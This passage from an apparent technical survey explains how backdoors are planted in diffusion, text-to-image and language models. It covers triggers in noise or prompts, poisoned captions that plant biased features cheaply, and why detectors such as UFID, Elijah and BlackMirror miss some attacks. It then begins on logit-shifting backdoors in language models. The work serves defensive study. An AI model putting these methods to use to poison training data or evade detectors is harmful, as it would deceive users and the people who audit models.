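$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z .$$

In words, it subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise, $\sigma_t z$.

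### Backdoors that move the noise

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced an attack called BadDiffusion. It adds a second noising process to the training, one that starts from the attacker's target picture $x'_0$ and drifts towards a trigger image $r$:

$$x'_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x'_{t-1}+\left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\right)r+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t .$$

Only the term with $r$ is new. Each step replaces a small part of the picture with an equal part of the trigger. On the schedule above, the trigger's weight is 0.72 after 500 steps and 0.994 after 1,000. The backdoored process ends in noise whose mean is the trigger, instead of zero as in the normal process.

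The network learns to reverse both processes. It turns ordinary noise into ordinary pictures and noise centred on the trigger into the target. While producing the target, it has to remove the trigger gradually, or the trigger would still be visible in the finished picture.

The last noising step added about 1% of the trigger, so the first denoising step of generation has to remove about 1% of it. The generation formula multiplies the network's output by 0.02 before subtracting it, so the output must contain about half of the trigger (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01). For ordinary noise, the output averages zero. This difference is a trace of the backdoor, and it exists whatever the target picture is.

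In Chou and colleagues' main illustration of BadDiffusion, a model that normally generates faces produces a picture of a cat when the noise contains a pair of glasses. Poisoning 5% of the training data was enough to plant the backdoor, and an attacker could also plant it by briefly retraining a clean model. The attack requires more control than the poisoning attacks on classifiers, because the attacker must change the training procedure as well as the data.

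Someone also has to put the trigger into the noise, because a random number generator will never produce it by accident. An attacker could do this through a service that accepts noise or pictures from customers, such as one that fills in damaged parts of a photograph.

The target in BadDiffusion is a single picture. Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, allowed three kinds of target:

- one specific picture, such as Mickey Mouse
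- a class of pictures that the model already generates
- a class of pictures that it does not normally generate

The classes are distributional targets. Suppose a model is trained on ten equally common classes and produces only one of them, horses, when triggered. Horses become ten times as common, so the KL divergence of the triggered distribution from the baseline is about 3.3 bits. Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of up to 96.9% for a class that a face generator already produced, and above 98% for classes from outside the training data. The quality of untriggered images hardly changed.

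TrojDiff's triggers are either a picture, such as Hello Kitty, blended into all of the noise, or a patch in one part of it. The attack needs its own version of the generation formula, which is a practical weakness because the attacker must switch the model to a different procedure as well as supply the noise.

VillanDiffusion, which Chou, Chen and Ho published in 2023, extended BadDiffusion to other kinds of diffusion model and to faster ways of generating images. As Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, point out, all three attacks follow the same pattern:

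$$x_t=a(t)\,x_0+b(t)\,\epsilon+c(t)\,r .$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ come from the normal noising process, which the defender knows. The attacker chooses $c$, which must rise from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. (TrojDiff also weakens the random noise, which Mo and colleagues treat as part of its trigger.)

### Solving for the trigger

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) uses the trace in the network's output to search for the trigger. The team included all three researchers behind BadDiffusion. The defender has the model's weights but no photographs, and doesn't know the trigger or the target.

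Elijah looks for a candidate trigger $\tau$ that minimises

$$\left\lVert\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big]-\lambda\tau \;\right\rVert .$$

The search adds $\tau$ to many samples of ordinary noise, averages the network's outputs and compares the average with $\lambda$ times $\tau$. If $\tau$ is the trigger and $\lambda$ is right, the two match. The search uses only the first step of generation because the defender knows exactly what the noise looks like at that step. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it needs no list of possible targets.

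An and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 after trying values between 0 and 1 on some of their models. Mo and colleagues call this a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. But the calculation above also gives 0.5 for BadDiffusion, so the choice suits that attack well. The criticism is more convincing for TrojDiff, which trains the network to predict only the random part of the noise and handles the trigger in its special generation formula.

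Finding a candidate isn't enough, since the search returns something for a clean model too. Elijah therefore generates 16 images from noise centred on $\tau$ and calculates two scores. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images,

$$S=\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert ,$$

so a low score means that the images are alike. The other score, total variance loss, measures how noisy each image is. A backdoored model should produce clean pictures from the recovered trigger. A clean model has never seen noise like this in training and usually produces poor ones.

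An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. They trained a classifier on the two scores from clean models and from models backdoored with a different attack from the one being tested. Its accuracy was 98% to 100% for every attack. They also tried a threshold on each score, set on clean models to allow 5% false alarms. Accuracy was then 92% to 100% for the uniformity score and 96% to 100% for the noise score.

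The recovered trigger usually differed from the planted one, but it still produced the target and was good enough to repair the model. An and colleagues also designed two backdoors to hide the trace from their search, and neither worked. This is encouraging, but two attempts by the detector's own designers are a limited test.

Only the uniformity score depends on the outputs being alike. If the target is a fixed picture, the score is near zero, but if the target is a class such as horses, it may not be, because the pictures differ from one another. The noise score should still work on the horse pictures if they are clean. The search for $\tau$ doesn't use the similarity of the outputs, so it could in principle recover a trigger for either kind of target.

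### Testing the trigger instead of the pictures

Mo and colleagues object to the uniformity score on these grounds, and cite TrojDiff's varied targets. Their own method, TERD, also removes the need to guess $\lambda$. It adds the same candidate trigger $r$ to two independent noise samples, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, and minimises

$$\left\lVert\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{(1)},t)-\epsilon_1\big]-\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{(2)},t)-\epsilon_2\big]\right\rVert-w\lVert r\rVert ,$$

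where $x_t^{(1)}$ and $x_t^{(2)}$ are the two noisy inputs. Each bracket contains the network's prediction minus the real noise. What remains should be the trigger's contribution, which is the same in both brackets and cancels out, however large it is. The last term, with a small weight $w$, rewards larger triggers. Without it, the search could settle on a blank image.

TERD runs the search in two stages. At the noisiest steps the target picture hardly affects $x_t$, so TERD can put a random image in its place and get a rough trigger. It then generates a picture from this trigger in ten steps and repeats the search with that picture replacing the random image. With the rough trigger alone, the average of the detection rates for clean and backdoored models was 61%, compared with 100% for the full method.

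TERD checks for a backdoor by examining the recovered trigger rather than the generated pictures. The search for a trigger ends close to a blank image if the model is clean, and at an image that moves the noise away from its normal distribution if the model is backdoored. TERD measures this shift with the KL divergence. When the trigger shifts the mean but leaves the variance at 1, a noise value shifted by $r_i$ contributes $r_i^2/2$ nats (about 1.44 bits each) to the divergence. TERD calculates the mean and variance of these contributions across the image. A trigger that covers the whole image gives a high mean, and a small patch gives a high variance.

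Mo and colleagues report that this test correctly classified all 100 clean models and all 120 backdoored models. It also made no errors on larger images of faces, using the settings from small images. Recovering a trigger took 11 to 25 minutes, while training one of the models took at least 29 hours.

Elijah did much worse in Mo and colleagues' tests than in An and colleagues' study. Its detection rates for clean and backdoored models averaged 76% for BadDiffusion, 50% for TrojDiff and 33% for VillanDiffusion. Guessing would average 50%. One likely reason is that Mo and colleagues trained it on 5 clean models and 50 backdoored ones that shared the same trigger and target, whereas An and colleagues used a much more varied collection.

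TERD became less reliable when the trigger was very weak, at about a tenth of its usual strength for TrojDiff. These models also produced visibly worse ordinary images, so a user might have rejected them anyway.

### Using more than one step

Truong and Le argued in 2024 that Elijah loses information by using only the first step of generation. Their method, PureDiffusion, requires the trace to persist through many steps:

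$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left\lVert\,\epsilon_\theta\big(x_t(r,\epsilon),t\big)-\lambda_t\,r\,\right\rVert^2 .$$

This needs a value of $\lambda$ for every step. For BadDiffusion, Truong and Le derived

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\right)\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t},$$

which depends on the noise schedule but not on the trigger. A defender who can't see the schedule can copy the suspect model, plant a known trigger in the copy and measure $\lambda_t$ there.

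Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, extended the method to all three attacks. They limited the search to the first 50 steps of generation to save computation, and a search took about 40 seconds. On the 1,000-step schedule, the formula gives 0.50 at every one of those 50 steps, so for BadDiffusion the improvement over Elijah probably comes from checking several steps rather than from a better $\lambda$. The 2025 version also adds a second stage with almost the same formula as TERD's comparison of two noise samples.

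PureDiffusion then applies two tests and flags a model if either is positive. The first is positive if the average distance between generated images is at least five times as large without the recovered trigger as with it. The second measures the KL divergence of the recovered trigger from ordinary noise, as TERD does.

Truong and Le compared the three detectors on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The usual triggers, such as a white or grey box and a small stop sign, came from the attack papers. Truong and Le chose the difficult triggers themselves, including a larger stop sign and warning signs.

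| Attack | Detector | Usual triggers: caught | Usual triggers: false alarms | Difficult triggers: caught | Difficult triggers: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Elijah | 89.1% | 53.2% | 25.0% | 49.9% |
| BadDiffusion | TERD | 96.2% | 0% | 11.7% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion | PureDiffusion | 100% | 0% | 92.6% | 0% |
| TrojDiff | Elijah | 43.2% | 12.8% | 15.9% | 17.2% |
| TrojDiff | TERD | 92.5% | 0% | 65.5% | 0% |
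| TrojDiff | PureDiffusion | 100% | 0% | 98.3% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | Elijah | 11.5% | 39.9% | 8.2% | 31.6% |
| VillanDiffusion | TERD | 88.9% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 13.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | PureDiffusion | 100% | 0% | 76.2% | 4.3% |

TERD's perfect record did not hold for the difficult triggers. With BadDiffusion, it missed 88% of the backdoored models and raised no false alarms, so a user would have had no warning that the test was failing. Its search for the trigger had often failed. In one model, an 18-pixel stop sign was meant to produce a pink hat. The triggers that Elijah and TERD recovered never produced the hat, while PureDiffusion's produced it 69% of the time. Elijah and TERD also had trouble when the attacker had poisoned only about 10% of the training data.

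In tests on VillanDiffusion, Elijah flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones, so its settings were probably wrong for these models. Both unfavourable retests of Elijah also come from researchers who were presenting a competing method. PureDiffusion's figures deserve similar caution, since its designers chose the difficult triggers.

### When the outputs vary

The comparison in the table used only two target pictures, one of a hat and one of a cat, so it gives little evidence about varied outputs. Truong and Le ran a separate experiment on models with three target pictures. The similarity test caught 52% of the backdoored models, with 6.8% false alarms. The test of the trigger's own distribution caught 97%, with 1.2% false alarms.

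The similarity test struggles because a trigger can lead to several different pictures. If a trigger leads to three pictures equally often, two triggered images show the same picture only a third of the time. If the three pictures differ from one another as much as ordinary images do, the average distance between triggered images falls by about a third, far less than the fivefold drop the test requires. The test may still have detected half of the models because some recovered triggers led mainly to one picture.

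Truong and Le report that the two tests together caught 98%, with 1.1% false alarms. That can't be right if the tests ran with the same settings as before, because the similarity test alone had 6.8% false alarms, and flagging a model when either test is positive can't produce fewer. The figures for each test on its own are therefore safer evidence.

They show that changing outputs can defeat an output-based test while leaving the trigger recoverable. **The attacker has to shift the noise to activate the backdoor, and the defender can use that shift to solve for the trigger.** The claim that detection misses distributional backdoors is therefore too strong for this kind of model, at least when the defender has the weights and the trigger shifts the noise clearly. Three fixed pictures are much less varied than a whole class of horse images, so the experiment only partly tests distributional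 targets.

A recovered trigger may also be hard to use. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) tested Elijah on a subtle backdoor with several possible outputs. Elijah often recovered a trigger, but many of the resulting images were too weak or ambiguous to show that anything was wrong. The defender had to repeat the search for each class label and generate 512 images each time, or 5,120 images for a model with ten classes. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 generally gave clearer results, but the defender still had to inspect the images.

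### Checking the noise before it reaches the model

A company that accepts noise from its customers can check it without searching the model for a trigger. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts how often each value occurs in the incoming noise and uses KL divergence to compare the counts with those for ordinary noise. Samples of ordinary noise also differ a little, so the method measures the divergence on many clean samples and flags an input only if its divergence is more than three standard deviations above their mean. More than 99.8% of ordinary noise should pass. In the paper's tests, the check detected every trigger taken from earlier attacks.

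Such a check can work on a single input because a visible trigger changes so many values at once. For example, a white patch of 14 by 14 pixels that raises each pixel's three colour values by 1 shifts 588 values. Its KL divergence from ordinary noise is 588/2 = 294 nats, or about 424 bits, compared with 0.80 bits from one triggered answer in the invented coffee example.

A defender needs to know the trigger to use all of this evidence. TERD first recovers the trigger, then compares how probable the incoming noise is with and without it. Mo and colleagues report no errors on samples of 50,000 inputs, with each check taking less than 0.003 seconds. DisDet uses less of the evidence because it ignores where in the image the values occur, but it can run without a recovered trigger. It can't identify a backdoored model until a triggered input arrives.

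Later triggers made to resemble ordinary noise passed Sui and colleagues' check almost every time. Truong and Le's test of the trigger's distribution detected only 24% of models backdoored with such triggers. Their similarity test still detected 97% of those models, which suggests that the outputs were alike. They did not report testing models that combined such triggers with varied outputs.

*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) still lists TERD and PureDiffusion among the defences for diffusion models that generate images without a prompt, and reports that defenders without access to a model's internals have limited options. Neither method helps when the trigger is in a text prompt, because the starting noise then contains no shift to recover.

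## What do backdoored text-to-image models change, and which checks miss it?

A text-to-image model generates an image from noise and a written prompt, so an attacker can put the trigger in the prompt and leave the noise unchanged. The trigger may be a word that users often type.

### How a prompt steers the image

Most studies of these attacks use Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download. It has three main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of numbers called an embedding. A denoising network then removes noise as in other diffusion models, but it also takes the embedding as input and works on a compressed version of the picture. A decoder expands this compressed version into the finished image.

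At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the embedding $c$ of the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt, $\varnothing$. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, give the formula that combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

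Here $z_t$ is the compressed, noisy picture at step $t$. The difference in brackets is the prompt's contribution, and the guidance scale $s$ amplifies it so that the image follows the prompt closely. A common setting is $s = 7.5$, which also multiplies a trigger word's contribution by 7.5.

The embedding enters the network through cross-attention layers, which calculate how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. An attention map plots one word's influence across the picture. For the prompt "a dog runs across the field", the map for "dog" is normally brightest where the dog appears.

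### From the whole image to one object

Rickrolling, an attack that Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting published in 2023, changes only the text encoder. When the prompt contains the trigger, the encoder produces the embedding of a different prompt chosen by the attacker, and the unmodified denoising network draws that prompt instead. The trigger can be a single unusual letter. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used "ô", so "a phôto of a dog" gave a picture of a cat. Another version of Rickrolling keeps the prompt's content and adds an attribute, such as black-and-white. VillanDiffusion also has a prompt-triggered version, in which a word such as "latte" makes the model produce one fixed picture.

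BadT2I, the attack that Zhai and colleagues introduced, retrains the denoising network. Its usual trigger is a zero-width space, a character that the text encoder reads but a person can't see. They planted three kinds of target:

- a small picture in the upper-left part of the image, with attack success rates of 88.5% to 98.8%
- a different object, with a cat replacing a dog (65.8%) or a bicycle replacing a motorbike (73.0%)
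- a style, such as a black-and-white photograph or a watercolour (60.1% to 75.7%)

Without the trigger, the backdoored models produced images about as good as the clean model's, with Fréchet Inception Distances between 12.75 and 13.44, compared with 12.97 for the clean model. The dog-to-cat backdoor also affected a word that had not appeared in the backdoor training. When a triggered prompt asked for a puppy, the model drew a kitten. The trigger's attention maps showed that it influenced the patch in the patch attack, the cat's nose, whiskers and ears in the object attack, and the whole picture in the style attack.

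EvilEdit swaps objects without any training by directly editing the model's cross-attention weights, so that a phrase such as "beautiful cat" produces a zebra. It is less reliable than BadT2I, with an attack success rate of 46.8% in *Backdoor Sentinel*'s tests. Other attacks abuse personalisation, which teaches a model a new object from a few pictures.

Someone who compares the picture with the prompt can notice most of these changes, such as a cat in place of a dog or a landscape pasted into a corner. A black-and-white photograph is harder to identify as wrong, because the prompt didn't ask for colour.

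### A feature that the prompt left open

In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that change only what the prompt doesn't mention. "A doctor is reading a chart" doesn't give the doctor's age, sex or skin colour, so the model has to fill them in. Each backdoor made one such feature more common when two ordinary words, such as "doctor" and "reading", appeared together in the prompt.

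The poisoned training data for each backdoor included 400 pictures that showed the chosen feature, with captions that contained both trigger words but didn't mention the feature. It also included 400 ordinary pictures for each trigger word alone, to teach the model to respond only to both words together. These captions are hard to filter because nothing in them is false. Some dataset builders use CLIP, a model that gives texts and images comparable embeddings, to score how well each picture matches its caption, and they discard poor matches. Naseh and colleagues kept only the image-caption pairs that passed the usual threshold, about 78% of those they generated.

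They then measured how often each feature appeared. For each backdoor, they generated 20 images from each of 300 varied prompts containing both trigger words, or 6,000 images in total. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, classified each image as having the feature or not. In a check on 500 images, its answers matched people's 97.6% of the time for skin colour and 90.4% for top hats.

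The table shows the rates for prompts with both trigger words, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The KL divergence compares the backdoored model with the clean one on only the feature in question.

| Trigger words | Feature | Clean model | Backdoored model | Increase | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 5.4 times | 1.10 bits |
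| Chinese, eating | Elderly person | 43.9% | 68.8% | 1.6 times | 0.18 bits |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | 8.6% | 68.5% | 8.0 times | 1.57 bits |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 3.7 times | 0.55 bits |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 18.2% | 80.8% | 4.4 times | 1.34 bits |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.9 times | 0.88 bits |

Naseh and colleagues summarise the increase as four to eight times, which is right for four of the six backdoors and nearly right for the yellow wall. It is wrong for the elderly person, because the clean model already showed one in 44% of images. Most of these shifts are about as large as the one in the coffee example, so a defender who knew both the trigger words and the feature could detect them with little trouble.

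An image can match its prompt and still come from a shifted distribution, because many different images match the same prompt. Let $s$ be a score for how well an image matches, and let $f$ be the feature that the prompt left open, such as a top hat or no top hat. The average score over many images is

$$\mathbb{E}[s]=\sum_f P(f)\;\mathbb{E}[s\mid f].$$

If images with and without the hat match the prompt equally well, $\mathbb{E}[s\mid f]$ is the same for every $f$, so the average score does not depend on $P(f)$, which is all the backdoor changes. The measurements fit this explanation. Naseh and colleagues scored the match with CLIP, and the backdoored and clean models never differed by more than 0.1 on prompts with both trigger words, where typical scores were about 20.

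They argue that users who get everything they asked for tend to overlook a feature they didn't ask for, particularly if it appears in well under 100% of images. This is plausible, but a matching score doesn't measure what users notice. The rates were also much higher for some short prompts. All 1,000 images of "a doctor reading a book" showed a dark-skinned doctor, and the average for a single short prompt across the six backdoors was about 94%. A user who ran such a prompt ten times might well become suspicious.

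The backdoors also affected prompts with only one of the two trigger words. For prompts with "professor" but not "cinematic", the share of women rose from 14.7% in the clean model to 59.7%. For "doctor" without "reading", the share of dark-skinned people rose from 16.6% to 33.9%. This could help a defender who doesn't know the trigger. With 5,000 nouns and 2,000 verbs and adjectives, the defender could test 7,000 single words instead of 10 million pairs, but would still have to guess which feature to count. An attacker can also reduce the effect of single words by adding more ordinary pictures to the training data, as Naseh and colleagues found. When Zhai and colleagues made "I love diffusion" the trigger for BadT2I, parts of the phrase also activated the backdoor until they changed the training.

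The poisoned pictures for one backdoor cost about $13 to $18 to make, including $10 to $15 for Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and $2.80 for GPT-4, the language model that wrote the prompts. Training costs extra, but the attacker doesn't pay for it if a developer collects the pictures from the web. Naseh and colleagues mixed 400 poisoned pictures into training sets of up to 200,000, and the resulting models still produced the chosen feature much more often than a clean model did. Retraining a backdoored model on as many as 50,000 clean pictures weakened the effect without removing it.

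### Detectors that expect the trigger to take over

Most detectors for text-to-image models check one prompt at a time and block it if it seems to contain a trigger. UFID, by Guan, Hu and colleagues, does this without access to the model's weights. It makes small changes to the prompt, generates an image from each version and measures how similar the images are. Very similar images suggest a backdoor. STRIP applies the same reasoning to classifiers.

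Li and colleagues measured these similarities for several attacks. With VillanDiffusion, triggered images had a similarity of 0.94 and ordinary ones 0.82. With the version of Rickrolling that replaces the prompt, the figures were 0.93 and 0.80. There was almost no gap for BadT2I, where triggered images scored between 0.76 and 0.77 and ordinary ones 0.75. The gap was equally small when Rickrolling only made the picture black-and-white. No threshold can reliably separate triggered images from ordinary ones when their scores are this close.

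T2IShield examines attention maps, so the defender needs access to the model's internals. Each word in a prompt normally influences its own part of the picture. A strong trigger can override this influence and make the maps for the other words resemble one another, an effect researchers call assimilation. DAA, another detector, also uses assimilation.

UFID and T2IShield both assume that the trigger decides what the picture shows and that the rest of the prompt hardly matters. Zhai, Li and colleagues call this "trigger dominance" in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*. Zhai, who also led the work on BadT2I, and his colleagues tested the assumption by masking one word at a time and measuring how the network's activity changed. Masking an ordinary word made little difference in prompts with a Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion trigger,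 but it did make a difference with BadT2I and EvilEdit, because the ordinary words were still shaping most of the picture.

The table shows the consequences for detection, measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector assigns a higher suspicion score to a random triggered prompt than to a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The T2IShield column shows the better of its two versions, and NaviT2I is Zhai and colleagues' own method.

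| Attack | What changes | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, new prompt | Whole image | 94.1% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | Whole image | 92.6% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | Whole image | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Rickrolling, new attribute | Style | 80.2% | 69.1% | 99.8% |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 62.1% | 47.6% | 97.0% |
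| BadT2I, sentence | Patch | 70.7% | 62.4% | 89.7% |
| Personalisation | Object | 68.5% | 64.0% | 99.8% |
| EvilEdit | Object | 57.8% | 42.7% | 85.5% |

T2IShield averages 95% on the attacks that replace the whole image and 68% on the others, while UFID averages 90% and 57%. Dominance doesn't explain every result. UFID scored only 72.9% on one attack that replaces the whole image, and T2IShield worked fairly well against the style attack. These figures come from researchers with a competing method, but *Backdoor Sentinel* reports the same pattern from separate tests. UFID scored 98% there on VillanDiffusion, 45% on BadT2I with the invisible character and 50% on EvilEdit.

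### Signs during generation

NaviT2I does not require the finished images to be alike. It masks each word of the prompt in turn, leaving out very common ones such as "the", and measures how much the activity of the network's neurons changes. Unusual words change the embedding more than others, so it divides by the size of that change:

$$V_k=\frac{\text{change in neuron activity when word } k \text{ is masked}}{\text{change in the embedding when word } k \text{ is masked}}.$$

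The suspicion score is the largest $V_k$ divided by the average of the values below the 75th percentile. For example, suppose five words have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0. The 75th percentile is 1.2, and the three values below it average 1.0, so the score is 4.0. The fifth word then has four times the effect a defender would expect from its meaning.

NaviT2I needs only the first denoising step for each masked version. Zhai and colleagues prove that in a well-trained model the prompt's influence on the prediction fades quickly as the noise decreases. They also switched prompts partway through generation, and the finished picture followed the early prompt even when the later one was used for more steps. A typical caption has about six words to mask, so a check takes seven steps, compared with 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID. On the same graphics card, NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds, T2IShield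 7.5 and UFID 33.

The defender sets the threshold at 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of clean prompts. If those scores follow a normal distribution, about 11.5% of clean prompts will exceed it. Li and colleagues measured an average false-alarm rate of 9.3% for NaviT2I, close to this estimate.

NaviT2I had its lowest AUROC on EvilEdit, where only 71.7% of its decisions were correct at the chosen threshold. EvilEdit's trigger is a combination of ordinary words, "beautiful cat", instead of a strange character or an invented word. Zhai and colleagues also tried using a writing style as the trigger, by rewriting prompts in biblical language. That backdoor worked for only 28.5% of triggered prompts and also appeared for 16.3% of clean ones, so it wasn't a real test of the detector.

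*Backdoor Sentinel* uses a different trace, which it calls temporal noise consistency. As a picture forms, the network's noise predictions normally change smoothly from one step to the next. A trigger can pull the process off course and cause a jump. The size of the jump at step $t$ is the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions,

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\big).$$

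The intended user is an auditor who can't see the model's weights. The company that runs the model supplies the noise predictions for each image, along with 500 clean prompts. The auditor uses the clean prompts to calculate the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of $\mathrm{TNC}_t$ at every step. A prompt is suspicious if its $\mathrm{TNC}_t$ exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at any step in the part of generation being examined. The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 to 6 and is largest where clean prompts vary least. A low multiplier throughout would cause too many false alarms, since each extra step gives a clean prompt another chance to exceed the limit.

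Across five attacks, this check was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I. The largest gap was for a personalisation attack whose effects appear mainly in the middle and later steps, after NaviT2I has stopped measuring. This check was right for 74.9% of those prompts, while NaviT2I was right for 52.7%, little better than guessing. For EvilEdit, the figures were 74.4% and 63.4%, so even the better check was wrong about a quarter of the time. The arrangement also depends on the honesty of the company that runs the model. Naseh and colleagues list that company among the possible attackers, and it could falsify its records.

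### Comparing the picture with the prompt

BlackMirror is a two-stage detection method that needs only prompts and images. Li and colleagues designed it for attacks such as BadT2I, in which most of the picture varies from one image to the next but one element keeps appearing.

In the first stage, a language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists the objects in the image. The vision-language model does this several times, and an object counts only if it appears in at least half of the lists. Objects that appear in only the prompt or only the image are suspicious. If a user asks for a dog with an umbrella and gets a cat with an umbrella, the missing dog and the added cat are suspicious, but the umbrella is not.

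Many harmless images also differ from their prompts, for example by including a tree the prompt didn't mention. The second stage therefore removes some of the correct objects from the prompt, generates five new images and asks the vision-language model whether each contains the suspicious object. If the cat still appears after the umbrella is removed from the prompt, the trigger is probably still in the prompt. BlackMirror raises an alarm if the average probability of "yes" exceeds 0.999. For a missing object, it uses the probability of "no". Similar checks run in parallel for patches and styles.

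The table compares BlackMirror with UFID on prompts of which half contained a trigger.

| Attack | What changes | BlackMirror: caught | BlackMirror: false alarms | UFID: caught | UFID: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Dog to cat | 90.0% | 14.3% | 76.0% | 52.0% |
| EvilEdit | Cat to zebra | 85.7% | 10.3% | 66.7% | 37.9% |
| Personalisation | Dog to cat | 95.7% | 0% | 73.9% | 51.9% |
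| Rickrolling | Dog to cat | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 60.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed picture | 100% | 28.1% | 83.3% | 0% |
| BadT2I | Patch | 96.0% | 16.0% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Rickrolling | Black-and-white | 100% | 20.0% | 64.5% | 68.4% |
| BadT2I | Black-and-white | 96.0% | 28.0% | 88.0% | 60.0% |
| Average | | 95.4% | 15.1% | 79.6% | 48.8% |

BlackMirror is clearly better than UFID on everything except the fixed picture, where UFID's assumption holds. In a second round with other targets, BlackMirror caught 90.1% of triggered prompts on average, with 11.0% false alarms. It caught only 52.0% for BadT2I's swap of a motorbike for a bicycle, possibly because the two objects look alike and the models count them as a match.

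False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from the averages. The paper's text gives false-alarm rates below 5% for BadT2I's and EvilEdit's object swaps, but its results list 14.3% and 10.3%. Triggered prompts would also make up far less than half of all prompts in real use. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 15.1% would produce about 1,500 false alarms for every triggered prompt. BlackMirror relies heavily on its second stage, which tests whether a mismatch persists. Without that stage, the false-alarm rate would be 93%.

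### Could these checks find a planted bias?

These comparisons include no attacks like those of Naseh and colleagues, so we have to infer from how the detectors work whether they would catch such attacks. UFID would probably fail, because images of dark-skinned doctors can differ in every other way. BlackMirror would have trouble for several reasons.

Most of the features aren't objects, patches or styles. An elderly person still matches a prompt that asks for a person, and a yellow wall is consistent with a prompt for a president writing a letter, so the first stage would flag neither.

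BlackMirror might well notice the top hat in the first image, since a hat is an object. But the hat would then have to appear in practically all of the five new images to exceed the threshold of 0.999. At the measured rate of 47.4%, the chance of a hat in all five is $0.474^5$, or about 2.4%. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would also cause many false alarms. In Li and colleagues' tests of object swaps, a threshold of 0.5 flagged between 28% and 50% of clean prompts. BlackMirror treats intermittent mismatches as harmless, and a backdoor that only makes something more common produces intermittent mismatches.

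The second stage might even switch the backdoor off, because it removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt on the assumption that they are unrelated to the trigger. In "a doctor is reading a chart", the doctor is drawn correctly but is also half of the trigger.

NaviT2I and the noise-consistency check have a better chance in principle, since neither depends on a mismatch or similar images. Masking "doctor" or "reading" would remove most of the planted effect, which might make those words stand out. But "doctor" also has a large effect in a clean model, and the results for "beautiful cat" suggest that ordinary trigger words are the hardest to spot.

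Naseh and colleagues tried to detect two of their own backdoors, but gave the defender the trigger words. They ran 100 prompts with both words and 100 with only the noun, then sorted the compressed images into two clusters before decoding. For prompts with both words, the figures for the two clusters were 28.1% and 70.2% in the backdoored doctor model, and 42.6% and 58.7% in the clean model. Neither pair adds up to 100%, so it is unclear what the percentages count, but the split was more uneven in the backdoored model. Naseh and colleagues leave detection as an open problem when the defender knows neither the trigger nor the feature.

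## What do backdoored language models do when the trigger is present?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a backdoor can influence each one. Some backdoors force the model to write the same sentence whatever the user asked. Others make certain words a little more likely and leave the rest of the answer normal.

### Small shifts in the choice of words

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, known as a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

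$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k}p_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}) .$$

When a backdoor has a fixed target, the trigger pushes the probability of one particular token to almost 1 at every step. A trigger with a distributional target changes the odds between tokens, and many of them can remain possible. Raising a token's logit by $b$ multiplies its odds by $e^b$.

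Suppose a model summarising a politician's budget chooses ten times between a favourable word and an unfavourable one, such as "ambitious" and "expensive". Normally both are equally likely. A trigger adds 0.405 to the logit of the favourable word, which raises its probability from 50% to 60%. The model might have chosen either word without the trigger, and one such choice gives an observer only 0.03 bits of evidence. But if the ten choices are independent, the share of summaries with at least six favourable words rises from 38% to 63%.

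### An insult and a security flaw

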